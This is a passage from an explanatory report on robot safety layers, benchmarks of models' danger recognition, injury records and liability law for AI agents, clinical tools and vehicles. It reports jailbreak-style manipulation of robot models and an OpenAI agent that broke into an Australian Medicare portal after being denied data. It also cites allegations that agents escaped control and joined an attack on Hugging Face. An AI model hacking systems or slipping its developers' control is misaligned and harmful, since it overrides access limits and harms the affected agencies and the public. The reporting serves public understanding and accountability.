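Much like the care-home robot, many humanoid robots use one AI model for planning and another for movement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, interprets the request, works out the steps and checks whether each has succeeded. It sends each step to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which converts camera images and a short instruction into motor commands. When told to put a watering can in a bin on the bottom shelf, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it a few steps to the shelves and put it in the right place.

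The planner is much too slow to control balance, which a two-legged robot has to correct many times a second. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models by giving them control of simulated and real robots, including a four-legged Unitree Go2. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, and did better when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot.

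A robot that works near people also needs a protective layer, usually made of sensors, relays and simple software. The layer measures how fast the joints move, how hard they push or how close a person is. When a reading passes a limit, it slows the motors or cuts their power, with no information about the task.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends this general arrangement, with fast safety reactions at the bottom and slow reasoning above. It warns that such systems usually fail through poor coordination, for example when it is unclear which layer has authority. If the protective layer freezes an arm while the planner keeps issuing commands, the arm may lunge if it tries to catch up when the freeze ends. Machine-safety standards require someone to restart the machine deliberately after an emergency stop, which gives the operator a chance to clear old commands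 first.

### Why the protective layer should not depend on the model

A planner can stop a robot too. Parada reports that ER 2 can detect a person who comes too close and bring the robot to a safe stop, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says the robot resumes once the area is clear. But the company doesn't offer this as guaranteed protection, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the same kind of feature in an earlier model as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The planner's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), also forbids customers to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including in settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, this ban rules out most jobs a humanoid could do near people.

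A model can respond only to what its sensors and tools report. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a simulated arm whose AI agent could read the position of the gripper's tip but not of the whole finger. When the gripper pointed straight down, the rear of one finger hung 12 millimetres below that tip. In six of the seven unsafe episodes, the agent moved the tip to 12 millimetres above the table, which left the finger a fraction of a millimetre of clearance, and the finger touched the table as the gripper closed. The agent could have inferred from a failure that it needed more clearance, but it had no way to observe how much. A force sensor with its own cut-off would at least have registered the contact, whatever the agent had concluded.

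People can also manipulate the model. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which users' instructions got AI-controlled robots to break their safety rules. The paper warns that an attacker could arrange a visual scene to have the same effect on a VLA. Instructions to the model can't override a speed limit enforced by separate hardware, because that hardware doesn't process them.

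The protective layer also misses some dangers. A robot could gently hand scalding coffee to a toddler without exceeding any limit, just as the care-home robot could hand over the wrong tablets. Preventing that takes judgement, which has to come from the models or from a person. Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that the others should cover, which works only if the holes are in different places. For example, if the protective layer relied on the planner to detect people, it would miss anyone the planner missed.

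### When cutting the power is dangerous

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that limits how often a machine's protective functions may fail dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to work when someone needs it, as when a relay sticks closed and the stop button no longer cuts the power. ISO 13849-1, a widely used standard for machine controls, grades protective functions by their expected rate of such failures. At Performance Level d, which the 2011 edition of the industrial robot standard required by default, the rate is between 0.1 and 1 per million hours. The higher rate is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 114 years of continuous running.

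Confirming such a rate by observation would take too long. By the rule of three, one robot would have to run for about three million hours, or 342 years, without a dangerous failure before we could be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million hours. So engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts and how they are connected. Suppose a stop circuit has two channels, either of which can cut the power. Each channel fails dangerously ten times per million hours, and a daily self-test finds any fault.

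rate at which both fail independently = (10⁻⁵)² × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

Now suppose that 2% of failures disable both channels at once, perhaps because the cabinet overheats.

rate of shared failures = 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The shared failures are about 80 times as frequent as the independent ones, so the safety of the circuit depends almost entirely on how separate the channels are. This calculation is hard to apply to a neural network, because no data sheet lists its failure rate and a second copy would probably misread the same scenes.

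When a protective function acts, it should put the machine into a safe state, a condition in which it does no harm. Machine standards distinguish three ways of stopping:

- **Category 0** cuts the power at once.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

A Category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, suits a fixed arm because springs then clamp brakes onto the joints and hold the arm in place. A robotaxi can stop in its lane and stay upright, but a humanoid falls over when its power is cut.

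When a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall tips over from upright, its top hits the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second. That is 28 times the 0.25 metres per second that the industrial standard allows a robot arm when a worker controls it by hand from inside the cell. A humanoid whose knees buckled would land more slowly, but it could still pin an adult or badly hurt a child.

A controlled stop is better, because the robot can kneel or sit before it loses power. But for the second or two this takes, the battery, motors, sensors and balance software all have to keep working. The protective layer on a fixed arm can cut off the control software in case it is broken, but on a humanoid it depends on part of that software just when something has gone wrong. In Nowaczyk's example of a safe halt, a supervisor blocks every physical command and calls a person. This works for his agent, which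 diagnoses faults in vehicle batteries, but a humanoid would topple if the block included its balance commands.

Designers can avoid the problem with a heavy wheeled base, which stays upright without power. They can also keep people further away than the robot could fall or stagger, which means fencing it off again. In early warehouse deployments, for example, Agility Robotics kept its Digit humanoid in areas closed to workers.

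### What the standards cover

| Standard | What it covers | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the cells they work in | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, such as mobile servants | Published in 2014, with a revision to widen it to service robots |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance actively | Work began in 2025 |
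| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in or near safety functions | Published in 2024 as guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469 | In development, to add requirements |

ISO 10218 is the most developed of these. The 2025 edition states explicitly how reliable each protective function must be, which the earlier edition left partly to inference. It also incorporates ISO/TS 15066's rules for robots that share a workspace with people. These rules limit how hard a robot may press on 29 points of the body, based on pain tests with 100 healthy adults.

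A humanoid can satisfy limits like these while standing and exceed them when it falls, so ISO started a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance to stay upright. It covers only industrial use, so even a finished standard won't settle what a humanoid may do in a home. ISO 13482 does cover homes, but it long predates language models that can plan a robot's work.

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function. At one extreme, the AI makes the safety decision itself, as when a camera model detects a person and stops the robot. At the other, the AI plays no part in the safety function, and the designers have separated the two well enough that the AI can't interfere. The layered design described above aims for the second case, where existing standards still apply to the protective layer. The guidance also permits the first case, but the developer then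 needs other evidence that the model is dependable enough.

Perlo and colleagues argue that current rules for robots don't suit those that are highly autonomous or keep learning. A certificate covers a robot as the laboratory tested it, but a robot that keeps learning gradually changes after the test. This objection applies much more strongly to the robot's models than to its protective layer, which the manufacturer can leave unchanged while updating everything above it.

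### Why a 96% success rate is not a safety figure

Google DeepMind announced a newer model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026 (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, an Apollo 2 humanoid picked and packed car parts with 96% success. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed. A reasoning model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

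凤凰网 also notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the speed of the line. If the robot made 100 picks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 99%. With 1,000 picks, the range would narrow to about 95% to 97%.

With a 96% success rate, the robot would fail four times an hour if it made 100 picks an hour. A protective function at Performance Level d fails dangerously at most once in a million hours. Neither figure can be calculated from the other because they measure different things.

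hazardous events per hour = picks per hour × share of picks in which the robot does something hazardous

The success rate doesn't determine what share of failures are dangerous. Most are probably harmless, such as a bracket in the wrong slot. If one in 1,000 failed picks flung a bracket at a worker, this would happen about once every 250 hours. If one in ten did, it would happen every two and a half hours. The robot's success rate would be 96% in both cases. Successful picks can also be dangerous, since a robot might place the bracket correctly while its elbow hits someone walking past.

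The reverse calculation doesn't work either. A robot whose protective layer stopped it before every pick would be very safe but would never complete a pick. A dangerous failure of a stop circuit leads to an injury only if the circuit is broken when someone needs it. To estimate injuries, a factory would need to know how often hazards arise, how often people are within reach, and how often the protective layer is broken or fails to detect the hazard, and it can't learn any of these from the 96%.

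### Can the models judge what is dangerous?

Language models have quickly become better at operating robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), they controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

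*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, ranks general language models first and second in its index, ahead of any system built only for robot control. The best system now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks in five benchmarks, up from a quarter of them three months earlier. Robots are still slow, though, and most tasks on real machines remain unsolved.

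These again measure task success, whereas Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks measure whether a model recognises danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, built from US hospital injury reports and the limits in industrial standards, and tests the leading models of September 2025.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scene | 92.3% right on average for the top three models |
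| Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% right for the top models |
| Recognise risks in a video | 27% less accurate than on text for Claude Opus 4.1, 40% less for GPT-5 |
| Respect a stated physical limit when choosing objects in an image | Violated in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

In the last test, a model was told its robot's limits, for example that the robot needs both arms for anything over 10 kilograms and can't lift more than 20. The model then had to point to the objects the robot could safely pick up. Most of the models' errors were about what the gripper could hold.

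Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury in a video were wrong by 0.75 seconds on average. At the walking speed used in machine-safety standards, 1.6 metres per second, a person could cover 1.2 metres in that time. Extra reasoning reduced the violations of physical limits, but it takes time that a robot doesn't have when it is about to hit someone. The smaller, faster models that could run on the robot itself generally did worse.

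The scenes were AI-generated, and these models are now old. Jindal and colleagues also showed that some of the weakness is easy to fix with training. After training on only 200 extra examples, their own robotics model broke fewer limits than any of the major models.

A model may recognise a danger without refusing to cause it. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a test that the group Robocurve published in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a robotics model called MolmoAct2 controlled real two-armed robots and received five deliberately hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. There were only two refusals in the other 280 trials. If every model attempted every task equally often, the model with 20 refusals refused that task every time.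 The count doesn't show how many trials would have hurt someone, because a robot can attempt a harmful task and fail.

An earlier study of older models reached a similar conclusion. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, says the scenarios included helping someone in a kitchen and assisting an older adult at home. The researchers based the harmful commands partly on FBI reports of technology-based abuse, such as stalking with hidden trackers. Some models approved taking away a disabled person's mobility aid.

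"At least one" is a low threshold, since a model that approves only 2% of harmful commands has an 87% chance of approving at least one out of 100 such commands. Even a low rate matters, though, because a robot in daily use will receive many commands. The researchers want independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

Google DeepMind has since released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of prompts that disguise unsafe requests as routine tasks. The company reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of such attacks, compared with 82% for ER 2. 凤凰网 presents these as scores on the new benchmark, but EconoTimes points out that the company did not say they were. Argon, the model with the 99.5% score, is not the one that moved Apollo's hands at Mercedes-Benz.

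### Who has been hurt so far?

Most documented robot injuries involve industrial machines. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots, which are fixed in place, were involved in 83% of the deaths. In 78%, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance. Sanders and colleagues (2024) found 77 robot accidents in US reports of severe workplace injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 27, mainly broken legs and feet.

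These numbers are small for a country with hundreds of thousands of industrial robots, but they don't give a rate because nobody recorded how many hours people spent near the machines. Fences protect people who stay outside, but many of the deaths happened when someone had to go in.

A robot can also contribute to injuries without hitting anyone. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries increased after AI-controlled robots arrived. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses and found about 40% fewer severe injuries in those with robots, but 77% more minor ones. One plausible reason is that robots take over the heavy movement of goods while the remaining human work becomes faster and more repetitive, a problem that an emergency stop does not address.

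The best-known cases involving humanoids are near misses and allegations. In February 2025 a Unitree H1 lurched towards spectators at a festival in China before staff pulled it back. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure, alleged in a lawsuit that its humanoids were strong enough to fracture a skull and that one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his claims. Few humanoids have worked among the public for long, so the small number of known injuries is weak evidence that they are safe.

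### Robots at home

| | Fenced factory cell | Home |
|---|---|---|
| People nearby | Trained workers, outside the fence | Anyone, including children and visitors |
| What triggers a stop | Someone opens the gate | The robot's own sensors, or a person who can reach the button |
| Tasks | A fixed set that engineers have tested | Whatever someone requests |
| Supervision | Trained staff on site | Usually none, or a remote operator |

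Home robots are arriving sooner than some experts expected. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes a set of household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson posted in September 2025. He thought then that home robots were 15 years away, but robots met the challenges within months.

Robots are still unreliable at many chores. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's results for its July 2026 model. An Apollo humanoid picked objects up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. It unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in only 36%, and it completed a dustpan task in 32%. A failed pick in a factory usually loses a part, but a glass dropped at home can injure a barefoot child after the robot has moved on.

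Homes are also dangerous even without robots. Jindal and colleagues cite US figures showing that more than half of preventable deaths typically happen there, mainly from falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. Limiting a robot's speed and force offers little protection against most of these. Even the contact limits may be wrong for a home, because they are based on pain tests with healthy adults, and a toddler's head may be level with the robot's hands.

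Stopping can be the wrong response. A robot that freezes while a pan of oil heats on the stove leaves a fire risk, and one that kneels on the stairs becomes a tripping hazard. A factory engineer can choose one safe state for a robot cell, but a household robot would need to choose among several. Making that choice requires understanding the room, so it depends on the models that the protective layer is supposed to work without. A narrower product that did not operate at stoves or on stairs would avoid part of the problem.

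Some companies use remote operators for tasks their robots' software can't yet do. 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 NEO humanoid in October 2025. Owners can schedule a session in which an employee guides the robot through an unfamiliar chore. The employee sees the home through the robot's cameras. The company said owners could blur people in the picture and mark areas off limits.

A remote operator can recognise that a child has picked up a pill, but only during a session and while the connection holds. An operator also can't react in time to a fall. The robot therefore still needs an onboard protective layer that works without a network.

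The cameras create a privacy risk that a fenced cell hardly has. Perlo and colleagues note that a mobile robot can collect far more than a fixed camera or microphone, including from people who never agreed to it. In 2020, contractors who labelled images for iRobot leaked pictures from test versions of a much simpler machine, the Roomba vacuum cleaner. One showed a woman on the toilet. The people in those homes had agreed to data collection, though some testers later said they had felt misled. A household that wants more privacy can refuse remote sessions, but then no trained person supervises the robot.

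## Who answers when each kind causes harm?

When an everyday agent makes a mistake, the person or company using it usually bears the loss. When a clinical tool gives bad advice, the patient usually makes a claim first against the clinician who followed it. People injured by a machine increasingly make claims against the company that built it. Courts have decided few cases about any of the three, so lawyers mostly argue from older rules.

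| Party | Everyday agent | Clinical tool | Robot or vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Limits its liability by contract | Rarely sued directly | May count as the maker of a defective component |
| Product maker | Limits its liability by contract | Answers for defects, and sometimes accepts liability for diagnoses | Main target of a claim |
| Deployer | Answers for what its agent tells customers | Answers for the clinicians it employs | Answers for upkeep, supervision and choice of task |
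| Professional | Usually none | First target of a claim | Answers if on duty and able to intervene |
| User | Pays for what the agent buys | Usually the person harmed | Shares the blame if the system needs a driver's attention |

### Does an agent's purchase bind its user?

An agent's purchase usually binds the person it buys for. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Its official commentary treats such software as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 protects these contracts only if the law attributes the software's action to the person it would bind.

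Software is not an agent in the legal sense, which requires one person to authorise another. If a human assistant exceeds instructions, the employer can sometimes avoid being bound by the contract, provided the seller had no reason to think the assistant had authority. It is unsettled whether the owner of an AI agent that exceeds its instructions could make the same argument. It would probably fail for the shopper who wanted cheesecake but whose agent bought a plane ticket to Japan, because the airline received an ordinary order with a valid card.

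The 1999 Act lets people cancel some orders they place by mistake when dealing with another party's automated system, for example by typing 100 instead of 10 on a page that offers no chance to correct it. That rule doesn't clearly cover a mistake by the buyer's own agent.

The best-known ruling on automated contracts comes from Singapore. In 2017, after a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, the trading firm B2C2's software sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal held that this breached its contract with B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority asked what its programmer had known when he wrote the code. That test suits a program with fixed rules but is hard to apply to a language model, because the model may make a purchase that neither its developer nor its user had thought about.

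A 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracting offers a partial remedy, but it applies only in countries that adopt it. Under one provision, the other party to a contract cannot rely on an automated system's action if it knew, or should have known, that the system's user could not reasonably have expected that action. An airline selling one ticket would rarely know this, but a shop that received a household's order for 4,000 eggs might.

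Providers' terms leave most of the remaining loss with the user. OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024 offered its services "as is" and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, which wouldn't cover most plane tickets to Japan. Consumer law can override such terms, but few people would sue over a sum this small.

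### Must a company honour what its chatbot says?

An early Canadian case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

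In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages over what Air Canada's chatbot had told him. Air Canada had denied responsibility for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument as "a remarkable submission". Under the ruling, a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and customers need not check one part of the site against another.

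The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, partly because the tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today notes. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats the ruling as a small step from existing law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving no information about the nature of its chatbot and failing to produce the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, so an airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot carefully might do better.

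Moffatt also had to show that his reliance on the chatbot was reasonable. Many opportunists would fail this test, such as the man who in 2023 got a California car dealer's chatbot to "agree" to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar.

Courts have recently begun to allow claims against the company that built the software, not only the one that deployed it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California decided in July 2024 that a rejected job applicant could sue Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent in screening candidates. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could bring product liability claims over her son's suicide. The judge treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Both rulings only allowed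 claims to proceed, and *Garcia* settled before trial.

Florida's own suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, may take the question further. It includes two product liability counts, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Attorney General's complaint also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

### When a developer's own agent breaks in

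When a developer runs the agent itself, the questions about users and deployers do not arise. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

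| Date | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told the government. The government took another nine days to pass the message up, partly because nobody at Services Australia opened the email for almost 36 hours. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

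Services Australia can be faulted for the vulnerability in its portal, but not for the attack. OpenAI was the model's developer, the agent's maker, its deployer and its user, so it had nobody else to blame. Punishing it is harder, because hacking offences generally require a person who knowingly gained access without permission, and apparently nobody at OpenAI intended this. A "failure to prevent" offence would avoid the problem by making liability depend on what precautions the company took. Britain has used this approach against corporate bribery since 2011. Australia's government accepted one recommendation to develop options for such an offence and another on reporting incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

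On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's existing laws over the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part. Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea that the AI went "rogue". It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, and that the company has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

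No court has tested these allegations yet. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That argument may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its rivals. It doesn't help OpenAI claim that the danger was unforeseeable, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every lab had identified.

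The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so the state doesn't have to prove what any victim lost. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting every misled customer as a violation would produce a far larger sum. The greater threat is probably the other orders California wants, which would change how OpenAI tests its models and take away any profits from the alleged violations.

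### Why a doctor answers for a tool's advice

A patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the injury. Clinicians can rarely defend themselves by saying that software recommended the treatment. Courts presume that the clinician checked the advice, because the clinician is licensed, trained and in the room with the patient. The clinician's employer, such as a hospital, is usually liable for the negligence too.

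In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out that the law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, because doctors are legally safest when they follow standard care. If a tool correctly recommends something unusual for a particular patient, the doctor takes a legal risk by accepting it.

Doctors also take a legal risk when they ignore the tool. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% if there was no AI and 50% if the AI had missed it too. The jurors were members of the public who read a short account, without lawyers or deliberation, but the gap suggests that a doctor who overrules a tool creates evidence a future claimant could use.

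It makes little sense to presume that a clinician reviewed a result when none did. Digital Diagnostics, whose autonomous eye-screening system was tested in the 900-person diabetic retinopathy trial, accepts liability for its diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI should do this. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance for its prescription AI in Utah. A maker can price this risk because it knows its system's error rate on one narrow task. The protection depends on how the maker's promise is worded, though, and a clinic that uses the system on patients outside its intended use may not be covered.

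### The overseer who takes the blame

Nominal overseers can take the blame for harm even when they had little control over the system's behaviour. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The person nearest the system absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

The usual example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Yet federal investigators found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to keep them from becoming complacent when the car drove itself.

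Despite Elish's argument, there is a good case for holding overseers responsible for some failures. The same investigators found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. She had accepted a paid job watching the road. If overseers never answered for anything, they would have less reason to pay attention, and companies could still market them as a safeguard. Doctors, too, are paid for their judgement and insured against mistakes.

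The reply works only if the overseer could have caught the error. A radiologist with time to read a scan unaided could have, but a nurse responsible for 20 residents and three delivery robots probably couldn't, and blaming her wouldn't improve the robots. It would be fair to judge an overseer's blame by the same conditions that make a sign-off useful: knowledge, time, visible grounds for the decision and freedom to disagree. A court can also divide the fault between the person and the company.

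### Autopilot, Cruise and the British alternative

In August 2025, a Florida jury divided the fault for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in 2019 with Autopilot, a Level 2 system that requires an attentive driver, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killing Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case was the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot, according to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*.

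The claim was based on product liability, under which a maker is liable for a defective design or an inadequate warning. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and set compensation at $129 million.

Tesla's bill = 0.33 × $129 million + $200 million in punitive damages ≈ $243 million

Punitive damages therefore make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes, and the split of fault didn't reduce them. If an appeal court struck out only those damages, Tesla would still owe about $43 million for a crash that the jury blamed mainly on the driver.

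Marketing was part of the dispute. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla video that said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". It was foreseeable that such a message would lead drivers to stop watching the road. In support of Tesla, Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible and that the award violates Florida law and due process. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) adds that the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry.

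The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the appeal is pending. A Florida bill to limit the liability of driving-system makers died in committee in March, Electrek reports, but its sponsor can refile it.

A driverless car company has no driver to share the blame with, and it also holds nearly all the evidence. This matters when the company reports a crash incompletely, as Cruise did when it was owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over, which is normally the safe thing to do, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first written reports to federal regulators left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete reports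 and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for each authorised self-driving vehicle as its "authorised self-driving entity". The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is on, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator takes on duties for the journey. If a company hides safety information from regulators, as Cruise did in the United States, its senior managers can be charged as well as the company. Victims don't have to prove a defect to be paid, because a 2018 Act requires the insurer to compensate them first and lets it then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

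The immunity ends if the car asks the person to take over and they fail to do so in time. The Act therefore abolishes the crumple zone only if drivers get enough time to take over, which in some experiments took them almost 20 seconds on average. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

The European Union's new liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

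The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and an AI developer as a manufacturer. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and warnings alone can't remedy that. Expected use includes foreseeable lapses of concentration, which would have helped the Autopilot claimants. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its own later updates introduce.

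Proving a defect in a neural network could still defeat most claimants, so the directive helps them in two ways. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume a defect if any of these holds:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage.
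- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defence. AI developers will presumably try this defence often.

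Each party liable for the same damage can owe the full amount, so a victim may sue the robot's maker, the maker of a defective component, or both. An attack by an outsider doesn't reduce the company's liability for a defect, which matters for agents that follow instructions in hostile emails. No contract can limit what the company owes the injured person, so a $240 cap would be void.

The directive is much less useful for the most common failures of agents. It covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work, but not purely financial loss. It would not compensate the cheesecake shopper for the plane ticket, or a company whose agent deleted its customer database. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make other claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025, so national law decides these cases.

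### One wrong medicine under three sets of rules

Suppose a man on warfarin, a blood thinner, needs paracetamol but gets ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely. After a week of taking it, he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

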